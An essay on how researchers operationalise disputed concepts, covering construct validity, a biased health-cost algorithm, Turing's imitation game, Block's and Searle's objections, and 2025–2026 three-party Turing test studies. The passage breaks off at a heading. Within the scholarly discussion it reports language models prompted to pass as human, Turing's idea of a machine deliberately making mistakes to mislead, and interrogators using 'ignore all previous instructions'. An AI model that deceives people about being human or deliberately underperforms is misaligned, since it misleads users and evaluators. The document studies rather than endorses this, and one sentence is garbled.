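# How researchers define and test disputed AI concepts such as understanding, trust and interpretability

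## What an operational definition is and how it can fail

An operational definition states the procedure a study uses to decide whether, or how far, a concept applies. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) gives the usual classroom example from psychology. A researcher who wants to study anger cannot measure it directly, so the researcher records how loudly people speak or how high their blood pressure is, and takes those readings as the operational definition of anger. Researchers with quite different theories of anger can then run the same procedure and compare results without first agreeing on what anger is.

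Artificial intelligence researchers rely heavily on operational definitions because they disagree about several of the field's central terms. They disagree about what it would take for a language model (an AI system trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer requests) to understand a sentence, what makes a model interpretable, and what it means for a person to trust one. They test for these things anyway. In 1950, Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a conversation game. Many later tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems.

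A procedure can give perfectly repeatable numbers and still measure the wrong thing. Physicists and psychologists had identified most of the ways this happens by the end of the 1950s.

### Bridgman on length

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman studied matter under extreme pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke at those pressures. He therefore needed a new way to measure pressure for each new record. Einstein's work gave him a second reason to worry about measurement. Einstein asked how an observer would find out whether two distant events happen at the same time, and showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Physicists had assumed that the answer was the same for everyone.

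Bridgman (1927) concluded in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". This strong view is called operationalism, and it holds that a concept means nothing beyond the procedure used to measure it. His main example was length, which he chose because it looks simple.

People measure length in different ways at different scales, and the indirect methods rely on assumptions about physics. To measure a house lot, a person lays a rod along it repeatedly, starting each time where the rod last ended, and counts how many times it fits. This is impractical for a large tract of land, so a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from its two ends, and calculates the other distances from the angles. This method assumes that light travels in straight lines and that light beams obey Euclid's geometry. For the moon, observers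 sight from opposite ends of the Earth's diameter, and in 1927 nobody could hope to check the answer with a rod. The angles for the remotest stars are too small to use, so astronomers rely on rougher inferences, such as those based on a link between brightness and spectral type found among nearer stars. Bridgman thought that a statement about a star 100,000 light years away was a different kind of statement from one about a goal post 100 metres away. Very small distances also require indirect methods. Physicists calculate the distance between two planes of atoms in a crystal by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light, so anyone who reports that distance has already accepted the theory.

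Bridgman held that, strictly, two sets of operations are two concepts and should have two names. He allowed them to share a name only if they gave the same number, within experimental error, wherever physicists could carry out both. The rod and the surveyor's instrument meet this condition for distances on the ground. But he regarded the shared name as only a convenience, and he warned that better instruments might one day show that the two procedures give different results. He was bothered by cases where the operations change and nobody notices because the word stays the same. Something similar can happen when researchers apply a word like "understanding" to machines as well as people. A few good answers from a child are evidence of much else about the child, but researchers can't assume that the same answers from a language model are evidence of the same things.

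### Hunger by the clock

Psychologists took up the proposal more enthusiastically than physicists did. Many wanted an alternative to introspection, which no second observer can check, and Bridgman seemed to offer one. The most aggressive promoter was S. S. Stevens at Harvard, who held that "to experience is, for the purpose of science, to react discriminately". Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, was less strict. He studied how rats solve problems, and because hungry rats work harder for food, he had to control how hungry they were. He operationalised hunger as time since last feeding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tolman never denied that hunger was a feeling. He wanted something related to the feeling that an experimenter could control by timing.

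Tolman's clock is a good definition for his purpose but a poor one for many others, and the philosophical objections start roughly from this limitation.

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that if the procedure is the whole meaning of the concept, nobody can ask whether the procedure is valid. If hunger simply is time since last feeding, no experiment could show that time since last feeding measures hunger badly. Yet people do ask such questions and sometimes answer them, as in an eighteenth-century example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to know the temperature of kilns so hot that mercury boiled away and glass melted. He noticed that pieces of clay shrink in great heat, and he based a temperature scale on the shrinkage. A strict operationalist would have to call this a new concept, about which Wedgwood could not be mistaken.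 But when he converted his scale into Fahrenheit, his air furnace came out at 21,877 degrees, and the chemist John Frederic Daniell did not believe figures like these. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, while Wedgwood's numbers put its melting point at four and a half times a visible red heat. Daniell based his objection on what people already knew about fire, fuel and metal, rather than on a rival thermometer, and that knowledge was part of what they meant by temperature.

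Carl Hempel, another philosopher, objected in 1966 that operationalism would multiply concepts endlessly. Length measured with rods would be one concept, and length measured with light beams would be another. *Operationism again* extends the objection: two rulers, two people using one ruler, or one person measuring on two occasions already involve different operations, so measuring the same length twice makes sense only if length is distinct from the measuring. Hempel also thought that operationalism misdescribed how science develops. Scientists look for a small number of concepts that figure in many laws, and they often revise their measuring procedures as the laws improve. Someone who identifies the concept with the procedure has to say that each revision introduces a new concept.

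Bridgman had an answer to part of this. He thought researchers had to demonstrate the unity of a concept, with agreement between procedures as the minimum evidence, and his critics were rather quick to assume it. But he conceded the main point, admitting by 1938 that his remark equating concepts with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

A more modest version of operationism survived. The philosopher Uljana Feest has argued since 2005 that most psychologists never held the extreme version, even in the 1930s. On her reading, they were specifying, partially and provisionally, which observations they would treat as signs of what they were studying. Feest (2025), in *Operationism in Psychology*, develops this into an account of how research proceeds before anyone understands its object well. In an interview with the editor of *The Psychologist*, published as *Scientific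 research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart* (Sutton, 2025), she gives the example of implicit memory, which influences people without their being aware of remembering. Researchers noticed that people could do badly on ordinary recall tests but well on priming tests, which measure the effect of an earlier exposure on a later response. They suspected a separate kind of memory and used the priming tests to investigate it. Such research can eventually lead to new measures that correct the old ones.

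This seems to me-free reading the right one for AI as well.

Treating a definition as provisional also suits research on AI, but researchers who do this need some way of finding out when to give the definition up.

### Construct validity

In the 1950s, psychologists who design tests worked out a way to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) starts from the construct, an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Hunger is an example. Cronbach and Meehl doubted that hours since feeding captured it, because if hunger means a need in the tissues, it also depends on how much energy the animal has spent. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct.

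In their worked example, an invented test, X, has a correlation of .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation). That is enough to support a prediction about sweating, but not the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. The researcher therefore looks for evidence that would distinguish the two. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible. The first two results fit anxiety, and the negligible correlations are evidence against ambition. No single correlation is conclusive. When an expected correlation fails to appear, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory that predicted it.

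Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this into two checks. Different methods of measuring one construct should agree, and a measure should not agree too closely with measures of other constructs. Measures of courtesy in a 1934 study of schoolchildren failed the first check. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty but at only .13 with a word-association test for courtesy, so the method of measurement mattered far more than the trait. A test of "social intelligence" from the same period failed the second check. Three of its parts correlated with one another at .23 to .31, but each correlated at .31 to .48 with the part of a general mental test that used the same kind of task, so the scores gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

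These checks have become more pressing as measures have become easier to produce. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, point out that a researcher can now ask a language model for many plausible scoring rubrics for one concept, each drawing the boundary in a slightly different place. The hard part is choosing among them. They note that a measure of trust should not simply reproduce income or the quality of institutions.

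The psychologist Samuel Messick named the two main ways a test can fail, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies them to exams where candidates may use an AI assistant. Construct under-representation means that a test misses part of the construct, as Tolman's clock leaves out exertion. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ because of something other than the construct. A candidate who pastes the exam question into the assistant and hands in the reply may score as well as a skilled user, and the score then reflects the assistant's ability.

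A valid measure can also become invalid. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its construct once people or systems are under pressure to score well on it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. For example, a vocabulary test gives a fair indication of how much children read, because children who read a lot know many words. If a school drills its pupils on the test's word list, their scores rise even though they read no more than before. Evidence of validity from before the drilling then no longer counts for much. AI developers can apply this pressure far more intensively than a school can, because they can repeatedly adjust a model to raise its score.

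### Cost as a proxy for medical need

An algorithm used in American health care illustrates these failures. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so they use software to pick the patients. Medical need is a construct, so the software's developers needed a proxy, an observable quantity to stand in for it. They chose cost, and the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. Cost was a plausible choice because sick people generally cost more to treat and every insurer has the data.

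In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of nearly 50,000 patients at a large academic hospital. If the score R measures need equally well for both groups, then patients with the same score should on average be equally ill, whatever their race. With Y for a measure of illness, the condition is

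E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black].

The scores did not meet it.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 43,539 | 6,079 |
| Average yearly cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Average number of active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Chronic illnesses at the score for automatic enrolment | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The main finding is in the last row. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of scores, and at that cut-off Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The second and third rows show where the gap came from. Black patients had on average 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that $1,801 less was spent each year on care for Black patients. That figure must compare equally sick patients, because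 the average cost of care was higher for Black patients overall.

Both of Messick's threats are present. Untreated illness costs nothing, so cost under-represents need. Cost also varies with access to care, which is irrelevant to need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, and so have higher bills. This gap does not depend on anyone gaming the score, so Goodhart's law is not needed to explain the result. Cost looked like a good proxy by some measures of predictive accuracy, but better prediction would not have helped, because an algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would still have ranked patients by the wrong quantity.

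A count of chronic illnesses is also only a proxy, and a crude one, since it treats mild and severe conditions alike. But Obermeyer and colleagues also found signs of poorly controlled illness among Black patients in laboratory results and vital signs. Campbell and Fiske asked for this kind of agreement between different methods.

To estimate the error's effect, the researchers redrew the enrolment list. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to NIHCM, a health-care research foundation. Black patients' share of the places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Chicago Booth reported that the algorithm's manufacturer then confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health.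 By one measure, this cut the bias by 86%. The new target is also a proxy and can be checked in the same way.

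## Turing's imitation game and the arguments against it

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) opened with the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately proposed a different one. He rejected defining "machine" and "think" by their ordinary use, because that would leave the answer to something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He wanted a question close to the original but much less ambiguous, and he based it on a game.

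Turing's imitation game has three players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The interrogator asks them questions, about the length of their hair for example, and they reply by teleprinter so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman is no use because the man can type the same thing. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part.

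Turing varied the details of the game. In his first description, read literally, the machine takes over the man's task of pretending to be a woman, and its success rate is compared with his. A few pages later a man takes the part of B, and the game is closer to the familiar one in which a machine and a human being both try to pass as the human. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing described another version. In that version a jury judges many times, and the witness (Turing's word for a hidden player) is sometimes really a man, so the jurors can't safely answer "machine" every time.

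The typed conversation stayed the same throughout. Turing liked it because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so a machine does not lose for lacking human skin, and because questions can cover almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and solves a small chess problem. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

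Descartes had already singled out open-ended conversation as the thing machines could not do. He argued that no machine could reply appropriately to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) write in *Can Machines Philosophize?* that Turing knew of this argument.

Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000 computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. People often mistake this prediction for the pass mark, but the game's standard is the comparison with the man, which has no set percentage or time limit. A machine that interrogators identify correctly 70 per cent of the time fulfils the prediction but may still fool them less often than a man would.

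### Definition, sufficient condition or thought experiment

Readers have never agreed on what the game was supposed to establish. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block treats it as a definition and points out that one popular reading is operationalist, so that being intelligent simply means passing the test. That reading has the defect Gillies found in Bridgman's view. Nobody could ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for an irrelevant reason.

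Turing's text better fits the weaker claim that passing the game is sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He considers the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He calls this objection "a very strong one" and answers only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does manage to play well. Shieber reads him this way, and Block accepts that Turing would have settled for a sufficient condition.

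Turing also called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes him at his word and regrets that philosophers used the game as a pretext for more haggling over definitions. But another philosopher, James Moor, pointed out in 1976 that if the original question has no meaning, it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether the new one is a good replacement. Shieber illustrates the point with the example of calculating square roots, which nobody would accept as a substitute test for thinking. People reject it because they already know something about thinking, just as Daniell knew enough about hot metal to reject Wedgwood's temperatures. Turing half admits this when he says that he can't altogether abandon the original question.

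*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) presents the game as a thought experiment about the power of digital computers rather than mainly a practical test. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can reproduce the behaviour of any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, and on this reading the game illustrates how far such imitation might go. Turing did say that he was asking about "imaginable computers" rather than existing ones. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004), remembered the paper as "propaganda" more than philosophy, and remembered Turing giggling as he read bits of it aloud. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described", which would be unnecessary if the game were only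 a thought experiment. Whatever Turing intended, philosophers have most often criticised the claim that passing the test would be sufficient for thinking.

### The objection from consciousness

Turing answered nine objections, and his reply to the one about consciousness did most to shape the later debate. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that nobody should equate a machine with a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had done so. Turing replied that, in its most extreme form, this view means that you can be sure a machine thinks only by being that machine, and the same applies to another person. People avoid this conclusion by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing suggested treating machines the same way.

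He added that examiners already play a version of the game in oral examinations, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot-fashion. Turing imagined an interrogator questioning a machine that had written a sonnet beginning with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator replies that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up as "an easy contrivance".

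Turing's reply is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty about other minds. But Jefferson's complaint was partly about what causes the sonnet, and a person can think causes matter without being a solipsist. Oral examinations work because examiners know roughly how students produce answers. No student has memorised a reply to every question that anyone could ask, but a machine might have such replies stored.

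### Block's lookup table

Block built his argument on that possibility. He first made the behavioural view as strong as he could. Human judges are unreliable, since they might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a stupid one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore dropped the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply. He also replaced actual behaviour with capacity, so that a paralysed person or someone feigning stupidity would still count as intelligent. He then set out to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

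Block's counterexample is a machine that looks everything up. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Suppose a very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that match everything said so far, picks one, and prints the next line. It can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, so on the behavioural view it is intelligent. Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

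Ned Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He would still call Martians intelligent if their psychology worked on quite different principles from ours. He excludes only certain ways of producing the behaviour. He compares his imagined machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves to the other board.

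The table would be very large. Block considered an objection that starts from an old estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible strings is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also described a more economical version that stores a branching tree, with one reply for each remark the interrogator might make. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, which gives (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. That is a huge saving and makes no practical difference.

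Block did not think this weakened his argument. If the behavioural view is a claim about what "intelligence" means, a single coherent counterexample refutes it, whether or not anyone could build the machine. Shieber, a computer scientist, agrees on that point. But he argues, in two steps, that the size of the table matters a great deal if the test is supposed to supply evidence about machines that could exist.

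The first step is to infer a general capacity from a few conversations. A witness might do well in one conversation by luck. Shieber compares the problem to estimating how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at random. If a witness can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it handles three-quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random is below e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

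The second step shows that no table could have such a capacity. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations the table must cover, so a table of *S* bits can cover only about log₂ *S* bits of conversation. Shieber assumes, very generously, that the universe could hold one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and rounds the total up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table that size could cover about 670 bits of conversation. English is so predictable that it carries roughly one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute.

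*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) refined the limit to about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times wider would add just over half a second. Allowing for the time signals need to cross the store lowers the limit to 27 seconds, and a stricter physical bound on storage lowers it to 18. At the same rate of speech, the five minutes in Turing's prediction come to 1,000 words, or 5,000 bits, which would require a table of around 10¹⁵⁰⁵ entries.

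I think Block is right about the definition and Shieber is right about the evidence.

 

No real machine that holds an hour's unrestricted conversation can be doing it by looking up whole conversations. Shieber acknowledges that this defeats Block's argument without showing that whatever passes the test is intelligent, since a machine could lack intelligence without being a complete lookup table. Block suggested combining a smaller set of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's, since a machine need only do as well as ordinary people, who ramble and misread questions. McDermott objects, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), that the argument needs an exhaustive table and can't rest on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". Shieber's first step also assumes that the conversations are a random sample. Interrogators who stick to small talk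 sample only a tiny, predictable part of what people can say, so success there is weak evidence of a general capacity.

### Searle's Chinese room

Block objected to one way of producing conversation, while Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, objected to any that consists only of running a program. His immediate target was a set of programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could give the same answer using stored information about restaurants. Searle wanted to refute the claim that such a program literally understands the story.

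Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he returns are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers look just like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing everything the computer does when it runs the program, Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the story either. The argument applies to any program, because a person could follow its rules without understanding what the symbols mean.

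The best-known response, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and the man still wouldn't understand Chinese.

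That answer is too quick, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a long book contains a short chapter. Defenders of the reply can therefore say that the man now contains a second system that understands Chinese, even though he does not. Searle considered this version and gave a better argument against it. The part of the man that understands English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese has only rules about which squiggle follows which. Searle said that insisting the Chinese part must understand because its answers are good assumes that good answers are enough for understanding, which is the point in dispute.

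Searle's opponents can make the same charge against him, because he treats the lack of understanding as obvious. Shieber calls Searle's premise "an article of faith that is too woolly to argue against". Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, found none of the refutations convincing but limited the argument to models that work purely by manipulating symbols. More conversation can't settle the dispute, because both sides already agree about every answer the room would give. Researchers who want relevant evidence have to study how a system produces its answers, as some now do with language models.

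### Seagulls and breakfast cereals

Unlike Block and Searle, the psychologist Robert French (1990) accepted in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* that anything that passed the test would be intelligent. He objected that the test is far too hard, and hard for the wrong reasons.

French imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they devise a test. They watch a seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens, and they certify the machine only if they can never tell which is which. Pebbles and balloons fail, as they should, but so do helicopters, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers' test is for flying like a seagull from their island, and French thought Turing's test was likewise for "culturally-oriented human intelligence".

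To show how a machine would fail, French proposed what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal associations that people form without noticing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster when they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could time a group of people on such pairs the day before, then give both witnesses the same task and pick as human the one whose times are closer to the group's average. If that seems unfair, the interrogator can instead ask how good a name "Flugblogs" is for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear. "Flugblogs" sounds awful and "Flugly" rather sweet, and French argued that such reactions draw on a lifetime of half-remembered words and experiences. "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" is another ordinary-looking question that a dictionary won't help answer. French thought that nobody could write a rule to exclude such questions,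 because ordinary conversation is full of them.

Such a failure is construct-irrelevant variance, because the machine loses marks for not having had a human childhood, which the test isn't meant to measure. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) in effect formalizes this problem. In its version, any system can play the interrogator, and the test is whether another system can imitate it. If the interrogator asks for a password that only copies of itself hold, an imitator fails however able it is, unless it can question a copy beforehand, in which case it may pass perfectly.

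French's argument counts against using the game to measure progress, because the game doesn't detect nonhuman intelligence or degrees of intelligence. It doesn't challenge the claim that passing is sufficient, and Turing had already conceded that failing proves little. French's further claim, that a machine would need to have lived a human life to pass, is more doubtful, because people's writing reflects many of their associations and a machine might learn them from text. In 2001 Peter Turney tried this with a simple program that counted how often words occurred together on 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, a reply to Turney, showed that the program failed even on easy examples. Language models learn far more from text than word counts, and they have since passed some versions of the game with human judges. Their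 success weakens French's prediction but doesn't quite refute it, because he had in mind an interrogator who arrives with polling data.

### A poor goal for research, and a defence

By the 1990s the game had become an annual chatbot contest, with a prize sponsored by the businessman Hugh Loebner. A program called PC Therapist won the first three rounds. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". The same year Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford presented a paper called *Turing Test Considered Harmful*. According to Gonçalves, they thought the game was a badly designed experiment because Turing kept changing its terms, and that the version with a man and a woman doesn't even test for an artificial human. They also thought human conversational ability was a poor goal for research. It is biased towards one species, and it is circular because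 the ability is defined only as whatever lets someone pass the test. Failing the test also doesn't show a research team what it should build instead.

Gonçalves defends Turing against six common criticisms, most of which he traces to Weizenbaum, who described ELIZA in 1966 as a striking form of Turing's test. He is most convincing when he answers the charge that Turing's 1950 paper is frivolous or contradictory. Turing had accepted chess as a test of machine intelligence until critics, including Jefferson, dismissed it as rule-bound and demanded mastery of language. Gonçalves also connects the man-and-woman game with Jefferson's remarks about sex hormones and behaviour. In his account, Turing changed the game as a concession to particular opponents, which answers Hayes and Ford's complaint about sloppy design.

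Gonçalves is less convincing on the charge that the test rewards trickery. He says that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, and he cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called one way of rigging a machine's education "a gross form of cheating". But in 1950 Turing wrote that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". Anyone who adds Gonçalves's condition also accepts Block's view that behaviour is not enough to establish intelligence, because an interrogator at a teleprinter can't see how a machine was developed.

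A related criticism is that people are easily fooled. Gonçalves shows that Turing knew this. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether people see intelligence in a machine depends partly on their own state of mind and training. Gonçalves suggests that he still wanted ordinary interrogators because experts tend to explain intelligence away once they know how a machine works, and because his prediction included a change in ordinary opinion. These reasons explain his choice of interrogators but don't make their verdicts more reliable.

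Gonçalves answers the criticism that the test is a bad benchmark by arguing that Minsky and other pioneers never thought of running it and used it to define the problem of AI in general terms. This is a fair defence of Turing, but it does not refute Hayes and Ford's advice to researchers. Gonçalves gives a similar answer to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argues that aiming to imitate people encourages companies to replace workers. He points out that knitting frames were displacing textile workers in the nineteenth century, and blames the way economies distribute the gains from automation. He may well be right about the causes, but imitating people could still be a bad goal even if it does not cause the problem.

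The last criticism is that we learn nothing about AI when a machine passes the test. Gonçalves names two discoveries: models improve in characteristic ways once they exceed certain amounts of data and computing power, and a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. Both are important, but researchers made them by building and training language models, and could have done so without anyone playing the game.

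## What happened when the imitation game was run

Turing left many details of his game open, including who the interrogators should be, how much they should know about machines and how long they should have. Researchers have had to settle these details themselves, and their results vary widely. Almost every participant identified one language model as the machine, while interrogators took another for the human in nearly three out of four games.

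The early successes owed little to intelligence. ELIZA convinced some people that they were talking to a person. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the program that won the first Loebner contest in 1991 misled interrogators partly by imitating human typing errors.

Language models made the game worth running on a large scale. In an online version called "Human or Not?", more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a single partner and then guessed whether it was human. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players were right 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent when the partner was a machine. A game with a single partner is easier for the machine than Turing's, because the player can't compare it with a person and doesn't know how many of the partners are machines.

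### Three players and five minutes

Jones and Bergen (2026) restored the second witness in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released their first results as a preprint in 2025 and added a longer experiment for journal publication in May 2026. The interrogator typed to two witnesses at once, another participant and a machine, in a split-screen window that looked like a messaging app. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was human.

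The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and, separately, 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. This produced 1,023 usable games with a median length of eight messages.

The machines were ELIZA and three language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. A language model starts from written instructions called a prompt. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

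| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators could not tell a machine from a person, they would pick the machine as the human half the time. Jones and Bergen therefore counted a machine as passing if the rate at which it was picked was not significantly below 50 per cent. Inattentive interrogators who guessed at random would also produce a rate of 50 per cent, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, so most of them were paying attention.

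The criterion is also easier to meet in a small study, because with fewer games it is harder to show that a machine did worse than chance. Including ELIZA doesn't fix this. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt met the criterion when interrogators picked it as the human in 42 per cent of 76 games, but the same percentage over twice as many games would have failed. This doubt doesn't apply to GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, which interrogators in both groups picked significantly more often than the real person.

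Turing's prediction, that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, was much easier to fulfil. Interrogators were right only 64 per cent of the time even against GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt.

### What interrogators asked

Turing imagined an interrogator who asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, but the real interrogators mostly chatted. They made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. These games are far from the random sample of conversations that Shieber's argument requires.

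The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for derailing a language model, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Few people did either, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about being in love, or feeling the wind on one's face, that they can easily imitate these experiences.

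When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). A gap in a witness's knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for calling it human. Interrogators also sometimes judged ELIZA human because they thought it too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. In 1950 a machine had to seem clever enough to be a person, but these interrogators had modern chatbots in mind, so they were suspicious of a witness that seemed too clever or polite.

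Jones and Bergen deny that the models passed by superficial tricks alone. They argue that a machine in a three-party game has to seem more human than a real person. This argument is only partly convincing, because if both witnesses can manage five minutes of small talk, a difference in style may decide the verdict, and only the machine had instructions about style. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

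### Prompt, model and time

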